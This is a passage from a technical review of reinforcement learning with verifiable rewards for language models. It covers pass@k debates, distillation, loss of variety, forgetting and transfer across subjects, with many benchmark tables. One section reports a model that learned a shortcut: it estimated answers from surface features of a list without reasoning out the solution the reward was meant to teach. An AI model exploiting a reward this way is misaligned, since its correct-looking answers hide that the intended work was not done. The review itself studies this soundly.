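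Lu measured how much the denser signal helps. He trained a base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less compute. The rollouts were thousands of tokens long, so the number of signals per rollout grew by a much larger factor than the savings in compute. Counting bits would therefore have correctly predicted which method was faster, but greatly overestimated the difference.

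Distillation couldn't replace reinforcement learning in this experiment, because Lu had to run reinforcement learning first to get a teacher. A developer of the world's strongest model has no stronger teacher to use. Lu interprets reinforcement learning as mostly a search for good strategies, which take little compute to pass on once a model has found them. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends sparse rewards for models that can discover better behaviour, and a teacher's dense signal for compressing that behaviour into another model.

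One way around this is to make a model its own teacher by giving it extra information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) attributes the bottleneck to the single-number reward and notes that many environments also return text, such as error messages. Dwarkesh Patel describes a version for learning at work. After a long session, a copy of the model with the whole session in its context acts as teacher, and training moves a copy without that context towards the same predictions. This needs no verifier, so it could extend to tasks that no program can check, but it depends on the model having drawn the right lessons from the session.

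### Keeping breadth and adding it

Patel also argues that learning little may be an advantage. Reinforcement learning changes a model only as much as the rewarded outcome requires, so it is less likely to overwrite other abilities. Lu found that supervised fine-tuning does not offer the same protection. Even fine-tuning a model on its own unfiltered answers made it worse at following instructions, because random variation in each batch gradually moved it away from the original model.

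The bit count alone doesn't guarantee this protection. Schulman's proof limits how much information about the reward an update can contain, but the update also contains random details of the rollouts, which can change the parameters too. In tests by Hu and colleagues, one model trained on code lost 23 points on other tasks.

Distillation, which provides a dense signal, can repair some losses. Lu trained a model on a company's documents mixed with chat data, which raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36% but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 79%. After distillation from the original model, the IFEval score recovered to 83% and the score on company questions rose to 41%.

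Adding breadth is harder than preserving it. Patel says the laboratories are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will teach models general skills, such as recovering from mistakes on a long project. The small amount of information in each pass or fail doesn't rule this out, but long tasks require far more compute than short ones. A million tasks with 16 attempts each would take under 1% of the FLOPs that Reflection used to pre-train Beam if each attempt used 10,000 tokens, and about 90% if each used a million. These figures don't include building the environments.

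Those 16 million attempts would still yield at most two megabytes of information. That is far too little to teach a model the contents of medicine or law, which have to come from text, just as Lu's model learned about the company from its documents. Ord's argument is therefore a strong one about how little new knowledge pass-or-fail training can add. It is much weaker when applied to skills, because a habit such as checking one's work may take very few bits to learn. Those few bits will improve the model broadly if the habit carries over from equations to other work, such as contracts. If it doesn't carry over, getting more information from each attempt at an equation won't help with contracts either.

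## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or selects existing ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to give correct solutions it could already produce after pre-training. If it only does the latter, the gains stop once the model gives its best available answer every time, and only a better base model can improve results further. If it also adds abilities, developers have more reason to keep moving compute into reinforcement learning.

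### Giving the base model many attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether RLVR adds abilities by measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. A model that has learned to solve new problems should beat its base model however many attempts both get. The researchers took models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, sampled up to 1,024 answers to each problem, and compared scores before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher when *k* was small, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points more than its trained version at 128 attempts.

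In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

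A model's average can rise while it loses problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero. The benchmark scores are then:

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

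Something similar happened on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of them at least once, and the trained version solved 19, all of which the base version also solved.

The evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't greatly raise pass@k at large *k* is stronger than the evidence that it lowers it. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on the new Omni-MATH problems about equal to the base model's or slightly higher. But fine-tuning a similar model on solutions from DeepSeek's R1 raised pass@k at every *k*, so the network could have learned more.

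Even if reinforcement learning only selects abilities the base model already has, these models were far from the limit of what selection could achieve. After 450 training steps, the trained model solved 28% of the new problems on the first attempt, whereas the base model had solved 69% within 256 attempts.

### Lucky guesses

Base models may solve some problems by luck when given many attempts. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time.

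*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts a correct answer only if a judge model also rates the chain of thought as correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its base model for every number of attempts *k* up to 1,024.

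Checking only the final answer can improve reasoning if sound reasoning is more likely to produce the right answer. Suppose that 20% of a model's attempts use sound reasoning, and that 90% of those reach the right answer, compared with 10% of the rest. Under GRPO, sound attempts then have an average advantage of about +1.46 and unsound ones about −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning, provided that the model already produces some.

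The judge is the weak part of this measure. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions, so that the steps were no longer consistent. The judge that Wen and colleagues used approved 90% of the originals and 92% of the altered versions. Its approval therefore doesn't establish that the reasoning is correct, though it may still detect when a solution has hardly any reasoning, which matters more for spotting guesses.

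Other evidence suggests that luck explains only part of the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one sound chain of thought for five of the six problems they could classify. They also saw base models overtake trained ones in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

### What counts as already present

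Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, give the selection view a mathematical form. They consider training that maximises the reward minus *β* times the KL divergence from the base model. If the base model solves a problem with probability *Q*, the best possible trained model solves it with probability

*aQ* ÷ (1 − *Q* + *aQ*), where *a* = e^(1/*β*)

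Training multiplies the odds of success by *a*. With *a* = 100, a 1% chance becomes 50%, a one-in-a-million chance becomes one in ten thousand, and a zero chance stays at zero. Ni and colleagues conclude that GRPO can't discover solutions that the base model lacks.

However, a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, so no solution is completely absent. The formula also treats each problem separately, but training on one problem changes the model's chances on others. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the solution about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model will complete the solution about 12% of the time. Reinforcement learning has only strengthened steps that the base model could already take, but the model can now solve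 a problem that the base model was very unlikely to solve in any practical number of attempts.

### Combining skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested this kind of learning with string functions they invented, so that the model couldn't have seen them in pre-training. The functions had uninformative names such as func_16. The model first learned each one separately, with its definition in view. The researchers then hid the definitions and asked for the output of nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x), 3).

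Reinforcement learning on single functions did not teach the model to nest them. When the training included problems that nested two functions, the model learned to solve deeper nestings that were not in its training. Fine-tuning it on its own correct answers did not have this effect. The skill also helped with Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target (95 + 18 − 14 = 99, for example), as long as the model could already do the basic operations.

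The trained model's advantage over the untrained one depended on the difficulty of the problems. A summary with the same title, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), reports that with many attempts, the gap closed on one-function problems and narrowed on two-function problems, but the trained model stayed well ahead on problems with three or more functions. In their own blog post, Yuan and colleagues argue that earlier studies found no new skills because they used tasks that base models could already solve in enough attempts.

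*Composition-RL* (2026) applies the same approach to ordinary mathematics, joining pairs of problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on these pairs, rather than on single problems, raised its accuracy on chains of three problems from 46% to 74%. Training on each skill separately is usually not enough. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had separately mastered two mathematical skills mostly failed at problems that required both, and scored near zero on problems that required a new strategy.

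The model also needs some early success. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, trained models on arithmetic problems that chained three to five parts together. Reinforcement learning helped only if the model had already seen two-part examples in fine-tuning. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result, but Yuan and colleagues began with chains of only two functions, which may explain the difference. A model that fails every attempt at a long chain learns nothing. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model trained with reinforcement learning directly on chains of four functions stayed below 3% accuracy. After a warm-up on worked compositions, the model began at about 40% and reached about 50%.

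A few outside examples can get a model past this obstacle in ordinary mathematics too. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that plain RLVR lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points across five models. They then ran three rounds in which a model learned from a teacher's solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of its ability before continuing with reinforcement learning. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. Part of the gain came from the teacher's solutions, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning alone created an ability.

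### Longer runs

Short training may be another reason for the negative results. In ProRL, a 2025 project on prolonged reinforcement learning, Mingjie Liu and colleagues reported that their trained model solved some tasks that the starting model had failed at every attempt. According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team found new reasoning patterns but also some loss in pass@k, and suspected that earlier runs had covered a single subject and stopped too soon. Wen and colleagues also cite another model whose pass@k improved at values of k up to 1,024, most clearly on a recent programming benchmark.

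Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, compared what changes inside a 1.5-billion-parameter model early and late in training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a line break. They trained one autoencoder on the base model and all its later checkpoints together, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

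Early training mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. To separate format from ability, Du and colleagues scored each answer both strictly, requiring the right number in the requested format, and leniently, requiring only the right number. A short reinforcement learning run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Boosting the formatting features in the base model, without reinforcement learning, raised its strict score to 19.2%.

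When training continued for 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The paper calls this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The gain amounts to 13 more correct answers on a test of about 120 problems, so its size is uncertain.

Prompting provided another way to estimate how much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from existing ability. On GSM8K's school maths problems, adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%. Prompting therefore matched nearly all of the gain from training on the easier problems, but only about a third of it on the harder ones.

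### Choosing between strategies

Krishnamurthy and colleagues controlled which strategies a model had learned before reinforcement learning began. Their problems used arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, so that 7 + 10 = 6. Each problem assigned new symbols to the numbers. In half of the problems, the model had to apply a series of operations to a starting number. In the other half, it had to find the starting number from the result.

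It could reason forwards, applying the operations in order, or backwards, undoing them from the end. Forward reasoning suits the first kind of problem and backward reasoning the second. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on solutions to problems of two to five steps, then tested them on problems of six to nine steps:

| Strategies in fine-tuning | Before reinforcement learning | After training on 2–5 steps | After training on 6–9 steps |
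|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both, at random | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both strategies learned within about 40 steps to match each problem with the right one. Training also improved a strategy a model already had, but only when the problems were harder than those in fine-tuning. The backward-only model's accuracy at finding starting numbers rose from 39% to 96%.

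No new strategy appeared, and the forward-only model still solved only 11% of the problems that suit backward reasoning. This supports the view that pre-training and fine-tuning limit what reinforcement learning can achieve, though the runs were short and the model was small. Choosing between two known strategies accounted for most of the rise from 47% to 96%, which shows how valuable selection can be.

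### How rewards reduce variety

Training can make a model lose a correct solution that was never penalised, because the probabilities of its possible responses must add up to 100%. Suppose a model finds one correct route to an answer in 20% of attempts and another in 5%, and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. The common route turns up four times as often, so training reinforces it four times as often. In an idealised calculation with very many attempts at each step, once the model succeeds in 90% of attempts, the common route accounts for 85% of attempts and the rare one still 5%. The rare route's share of successes has fallen from a fifth to about a seventeenth. With groups of eight attempts, chance makes this worse, because about two thirds of the groups won't contain the rare route at all.

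Favouring a common route over a rare one does little harm on a problem that either route solves, but another problem may need the rare route. Less variety also slows later learning, because there are more groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **A penalty for moving away from the base model.** In Ni and colleagues' formula, every correct route grows by the same factor, so the ratio between the two would stay at four to one. In practice, Yue and colleagues found that a small penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.
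- **More random sampling after training.** This raised the trained model's pass@k slightly, but the base model remained ahead. The loss therefore goes deeper than a preference for the likeliest words.
- **More attempts per problem.** Using 32 attempts instead of 8 during training improved pass@k a little, at a higher cost per step.
- **Different weights for different attempts.** Du and colleagues cite work in which learning from failures preserved variety while reinforcing successes reduced it. Cai and colleagues cite evidence that rare correct attempts need enough weight to survive.

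The choice of training tasks also affects which strategies a model keeps. When 90% of Krishnamurthy and colleagues' training problems suited forward reasoning, the model still kept backward reasoning for the other 10%, because it earned reward on those problems.

Users often want variety from creative work. Someone who asks for ten opening lines for a novel would like ten different ideas, but a reward that scores each line separately does not depend on how much the lines differ. Weng and colleagues improved their models' writing without much loss in mathematics, but their scores would not measure whether the stories had become more alike. If reasoning and creativity do conflict, a model's range of ideas may therefore narrow before the quality of any one text falls. Researchers could measure this narrowing by collecting many responses to the same creative request before and after training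 on mathematics, and counting the distinct ideas.

### From small models to the strongest systems

Wen and colleagues note that the high cost of RLVR has kept most studies to models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. The training runs are also small. Yue and colleagues trained for 450 steps, with 128 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem, for a total of about 460,000 rollouts. Reflection used more than 200 times as many rollouts for Beam. Larger base models have more skills to combine and succeed more often on their first attempts at hard problems.

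AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics, so they can't just be selecting complete solutions from their pre-training text. But they may still be selecting and combining familiar steps. They can also make many attempts and keep one that passes a proof checker, which amounts to pass@k with a very large *k*. Their successes therefore don't show how much reinforcement learning added to the base model.

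To test whether reinforcement learning added an ability, a developer could give the base model behind such a system the same tools, proof checker and compute for attempts as the trained version, and try both on new problems. If the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. Detecting a success rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million attempts.

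A test that takes less compute is to calculate how likely the base model was to write each step of a successful solution from the trained model. Yue and colleagues made a similar calculation for whole solutions to two AIME problems, and found that the base model already gave the trained model's answers a high probability. Testing each step of a long proof could show where the base model would have written something different. Shen and colleagues made a similar comparison for single chess moves, and found both selection and moves that the model favoured only after training.

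In controlled experiments, researchers can also choose the pre-training data. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small model that had learned only simple rules for rewriting symbols. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the earlier version had rarely solved even with many more attempts.

For a developer dividing compute between pre-training and reinforcement learning, it matters more whether additional reinforcement learning keeps raising pass@k at a practical *k* than whether the base model completely lacks the solution. The strongest evidence for a ceiling would be a score that stopped rising no matter how long reinforcement learning continued or how varied its tasks were, but rose again after more pre-training of the base model.

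## Experiments on transfer from trained to untrained tasks

Researchers have used two main methods to test whether training a model on some tasks improves it on others. Some compare published models with the models they were trained from. Others train a model themselves on one subject and test it on other subjects, which makes it easier to tell what caused a change. Both methods give a transfer ratio, which is the gain on untrained tasks divided by the gain on trained ones.

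### Published models before and after training

Hu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compared 18 published models with their starting versions. They chose models whose developers had disclosed the training data, so they could sort 16 benchmarks in maths, code and knowledge-based reasoning into trained and untrained subjects for each model. On average, scores rose by 2.87 percentage points on trained subjects and fell by 3.19 on untrained ones.

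Individual models varied widely around these averages. Ten of the 18 improved on the subjects they were trained on, and of those, six got worse on other subjects and four got better. The remaining eight got worse even on the subjects they were trained on, so their losses on other subjects may be due to poor training rather than narrow training. Three models lost more than 20 points on untrained subjects. Without them, the average change on untrained subjects would be a gain of 1.3 points, although the median for all 18 is a loss of 2.5.

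Some of the largest score changes probably come from the form of the answers. One model trained on maths and code fell from 64% to 7% on TabFact, a true-or-false test of whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer the scoring program recognised. The same problem can inflate gains. The code-trained model that gained 30 points on code and lost 23 elsewhere started from a version that solved 0.5% of MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and scored 77% after training. The starting version was a seven-billion-parameter model specialised in code, which could surely write simple Python, so much of the gain probably came from learning to present answers in the expected way.

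### One subject at a time

To isolate the effect of the training subject, Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Each copy practised on 40,000 problems in maths, code or knowledge-based reasoning, with the same algorithm and settings and a reward only for correct answers. The changes in score, in percentage points, were:

| Subject | Benchmark | Score before | Trained on maths | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
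|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | GSM8K | 74.7 | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| Maths | MATH-500 | 84.2 | +2.9 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 27.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
| Maths | AMC 2023 | 68.3 | +0.5 | −1.7 | +0.5 |
| Code | MBPP | 47.4 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| Code | HumanEval | 65.2 | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| Code | BigCodeBench | 11.2 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| Code | LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | +2.8 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
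| Code | Codeforces | 2.4 | +1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Code | Polyglot | 0.0 | +1.3 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Code | USACO | 5.2 | +0.3 | −5.2 | −1.6 |
| Knowledge | PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| Knowledge | MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| Knowledge | TabFact (tables) | 66.8 | +1.0 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Knowledge | LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | −0.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| Knowledge | FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

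Training on maths improved scores on six of the seven code benchmarks. Hu and colleagues attribute this to similar patterns of reasoning in maths and code. They had a language model label each step in solutions to 1,470 problems as planning, calculating, checking and so on, then compared how often each kind of step occurred. The mix of steps was most similar between maths and code and least similar between code and knowledge. But this similarity can't be the whole explanation, because training on code lowered two of the four maths scores and didn't consistently improve code scores either.

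Knowledge scores fell on average after all three kinds of training, including training on knowledge questions. The model trained on those questions did learn its task, since its rewards rose by 71% during the run, but its scores in medicine and finance fell. Pass-or-fail rewards can teach few new facts, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters stores few facts about medicine or law to begin with. Since training on knowledge questions didn't raise the knowledge scores either, the lack of transfer from maths is weak evidence of narrowing.

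The sign of the transfer ratio for maths depends on how the benchmarks are averaged. Hu and colleagues weighted each benchmark by its number of problems and repetitions, which gives a gain of 3.13 points on maths and a loss of 1.81 elsewhere, a ratio of −0.58. If every benchmark counts equally, the gain is 2.9 points on maths and 0.5 elsewhere, a ratio of 0.16. Repeating the maths training on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gave gains of 6.47 and 1.41 points under Hu and colleagues' weighting, a ratio of 0.22. The 1.41-point average includes a rise from 20% to 54% on medical questions and a fall from 56% to 40% on basic Python exercises.

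More training widened the gap between trained and untrained subjects. In a longer run on maths by Hu and colleagues, maths scores had risen by 1.7 points after 100 steps and 4.7 after 1,200, while scores on other subjects had fallen by 0.3 and 1.5 points. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) reports the same tendency in models trained on code, maths or common-sense questions. Performance on the other two subjects began to fall at about the point where the model's reasoning stopped getting longer and started to shorten. These runs lasted only 100 iterations. Such tests are also noisy. After one pass through the maths problems, Hu and colleagues' longer run scored 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 87.1% for their main run at the same point.

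### Which subjects benefit from training on others

A similar experiment on a larger model found much more transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects. "Simulation" here means predicting a program's output, or working out its input, without running it. The logic problems are puzzles, and the table problems require calculations from tables of data. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 problems from each subject, and another copy on all 18,000 together. The table gives the gains in percentage points, and the last column divides the average gain on the other five subjects by the gain on the trained one:

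| Trained on | Maths | Code | Science | Logic | Simulation | Tables | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 17.0 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.16 |
| Code | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 0.42 |
| Science | 16.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.32 |
| Logic | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.2 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.17 |
| Simulation | 13.4 | 5.8 | 7.7 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.00 |
| Tables | 11.5 | 4.6 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 23.2 | 0.24 |
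| All six | 19.5 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 23.7 | 7.5 | 21.7 | – |

No subject's average score fell, whichever subject the model trained on. However, the ratios depend heavily on how easy each subject is to improve. Science has a ratio above 1 because training on science raised science scores by only 3.7 points but maths scores by 16.5, almost as much as training on maths did.

In maths, training on another subject gave on average 62% of the gain from training on maths itself. The figure was 45% for code, but only 19% for simulation, 18% for tables and 10% for logic. Cheng and colleagues suggest that almost any reinforcement learning could bring out the base model's abilities in maths, code and science because pre-training had covered them heavily, while the model had to train on logic puzzles of this kind to improve because pre-training had included few of them. Simple maths and programming benchmarks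 improved readily after training on other subjects, but hard ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench improved less.

The same explanation may account for part of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues. Their starting model had already learned to reason at length by imitating DeepSeek's R1, whereas Cheng and colleagues started from a base model straight after pre-training. Much of what a base model gains in its first steps of reinforcement learning is the ability to reason towards an answer and state it properly, which helps in every subject. A model that can already do this has less to gain from training on other subjects. Cheng and colleagues tried to limit this effect by repeating the experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, which gave similar results, and by training until scores stopped rising, although the total gain still includes the early gain.

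Other evidence suggests that maths is among the better subjects to train on. Zhu and colleagues trained models in one of four subjects and tested them in another, using labelled examples from the new subject to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. In nine of the twelve combinations, this minimum exceeded the untrained model's accuracy. Maths training helped in all three other subjects, by as much as 25.9 points in general knowledge. The worst result was for models trained on database queries and tested in maths, where the guaranteed minimum was 4 points below the untrained model's accuracy.

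Harder training problems can reduce transfer. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the difficult maths problems, the model's final AIME score was 5.9 points higher than with the full mixture, but its score on HumanEval's short programming problems was 9.2 points lower. Removing easy problems saves compute, but it may make a general-purpose model worse at tasks that maths benchmarks don't measure.

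### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested more than 20 models that were good at maths and found that, for most of them, the gains in maths did not transfer to other tasks. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or family did. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently transferred better than those trained to imitate worked solutions.

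In a controlled comparison, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of maths problems by both methods. For supervised fine-tuning, a stronger model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept those with correct answers. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers. These are the average scores on four benchmarks of each kind, for the fine-tuned version that imitated the stronger model's long reasoning:

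| Training | Maths | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Calculated from score changes in percentage points, the transfer ratios for reinforcement learning are 0.80 for other reasoning tasks and 0.29 for tasks needing little reasoning. The ratios for supervised fine-tuning are 0.69 and −1.11. Excluding the one benchmark in each group with an exceptionally large rise lowers the reinforcement learning ratios to 0.36 and 0.15.

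Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, a study of a model's internal features. They trained two base models on maths, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised fine-tuning, and tested them on science and common-sense questions. The transfer ratios for reinforcement learning were 0.35 for the four-billion-parameter model and 0.11 for the seven-billion-parameter one, compared with −0.29 and −0.99 for supervised fine-tuning. Most of the smaller model's gain came from CommonsenseQA, where it had scored 20% before training, no better than guessing among the five options.

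Shi and colleagues then looked for the cause with a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared set of features. They selected questions that the trained model answered correctly and the base model did not, and searched for features that were more active in the trained model on all five tests. They found 50 such features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Switching these off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Turning them up in the base models corrected 12% to 56% of their mistakes.

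The overlap between tests suggests that maths training strengthened something the models also use outside maths, and that the base models already had much of the knowledge they needed. The size of the effect is less certain because most of these tests offer four options, so a model that was disrupted by training and chose again at random would correct about 25% of its mistakes.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

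The likely explanation is that reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it has just written. Suppose a model solves a problem in its own style in 30% of attempts and in a stronger model's style in 0.1%. Making it succeed every time in its own style only requires removing its failed answers, and the resulting KL divergence from the original model is −ln 0.3, or 1.2. Making it succeed every time in the stronger model's style requires answers it almost never gave, and the divergence is −ln 0.001, or 6.9, so the model changes far more to solve the same problem.

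Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model forgets more the further its outputs on the new task diverge from the original model's, and that reinforcement learning tends towards solutions close to the original model. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Llama and Qwen models. They traced reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to its use of the model's own answers, rather than to an explicit penalty for moving away from the original model. Huan and colleagues reached the same view in the ICML version of their work, where training on a model's own answers (on-policy training) transferred well with either rewards or supervised learning.

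Distance from the original model may not fully explain how training affects untrained tasks. In the 14-billion-parameter comparison, one measure of change in the model's internal activity on tasks needing little reasoning was almost the same for reinforcement learning (36.9) as for imitation of long reasoning (38.2), but scores rose by 8 points with reinforcement learning and fell by 25 with imitation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that divergence in outputs does not fully predict forgetting. In its experiments on a three-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's existing internal circuits, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

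These comparisons weaken the case against reinforcement learning in particular. If a model loses general ability after narrow training, imitation training may be responsible, and many published reasoning models began with a stage of it. A developer who wants to improve a model at maths without damaging its other abilities has good reason to choose reinforcement learning. However, the over-optimisation claim compares reinforcement learning with more pre-training, and none of these experiments used the same extra compute to pre-train another copy of the model. A model can also retain its other abilities without improving much at them.

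### Transfer between closely related tasks

Narrower experiments can show what a model has actually learned, because researchers know exactly how two tasks differ. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, generated random networks of ten variables, with the probabilities linking each variable to its causes, and asked models for the probabilities of particular outcomes. The questions came in three kinds. If one variable were a garden sprinkler and another wet grass, they would be:

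- association: the grass is wet, so how likely is it that the sprinkler was on?
- intervention: if someone turns the sprinkler on, how likely is the grass to be wet?
- counterfactual: the sprinkler was on and the grass got wet, so how likely is it that the grass would have been wet with the sprinkler off?

In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on one of three kinds of question and tested them on all three. In models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, reinforcement learning transferred to the other kinds better than supervised fine-tuning did. It did not in the model with 3 billion parameters, which rarely completed the calculation before training and afterwards stopped calculating and just stated an answer. The gap between trained and untrained kinds of question generally narrowed as models grew. The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the main fine-tuned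 models learned to answer without reasoning, but the results still suggest that a model must already be fairly competent before practice on one kind of question helps with another.

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, found that a model can give correct answers without using the intended method. One of their tasks was to give the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For the list 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the answer is 3, because the longest increasing subsequence is 335, 452, 606. They rewarded a seven-billion-parameter model for correct answers, then tested it on lists of lengths it had not seen in training. Its answers became more accurate, but it stopped writing out its reasoning and remained poor at naming the numbers in the subsequence.

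A simple statistical model could predict most of the variation in the trained model's answers from surface features of the list, such as its length and how often the numbers rose, but none of the variation in the untrained model's answers. The language model had apparently learned to estimate the subsequence's length, which is useless for any task that needs the subsequence itself. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded the whole subsequence instead, the most common of 256 attempts was exactly right for about 40% of the lists, compared with 8% before. The skills that transfer can therefore depend on how much of the solution the verifier checks, even when the training problems are the same.

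The other task was to choose as many non-overlapping activities as possible from a timetable. Here, rewarding only the number did improve the schedules. The model's most common schedule was correct for 34% of the problems, compared with 0.4% before training. Success on one task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will take a shortcut on another.

### From checkable tasks to conversation and creative work

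Nearly all the "untrained" benchmarks in these experiments have answers that a program can check, so the results are little evidence about transfer to work that no program can check. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, come closer to testing it. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts, either maths problems with an exact check or conversational requests scored by a reward model. They also trained it on checkable questions from many subjects, and tested General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers had trained on 46 times as many of those. The table gives average scores, with conversation judged by a language model:

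| Training | Maths and science | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 51.3 | 15.4 |
| Maths, exact check | 45.3 | 72.0 | 47.1 |
| Many subjects, answer check | 44.1 | 73.2 | 50.5 |
| Many subjects, 46 times as many prompts | 46.7 | 72.7 | 47.7 |
| Conversation, reward model | 46.3 | 69.4 | 70.3 |

Maths training raised the conversation score by 31.7 points, 5.4 times its gain in maths and science. A base model can barely hold a conversation, so almost any training in answering questions would help. A better comparison than this transfer ratio is with direct training on conversation, which added 54.9 points. Maths training achieved 58% of that gain.

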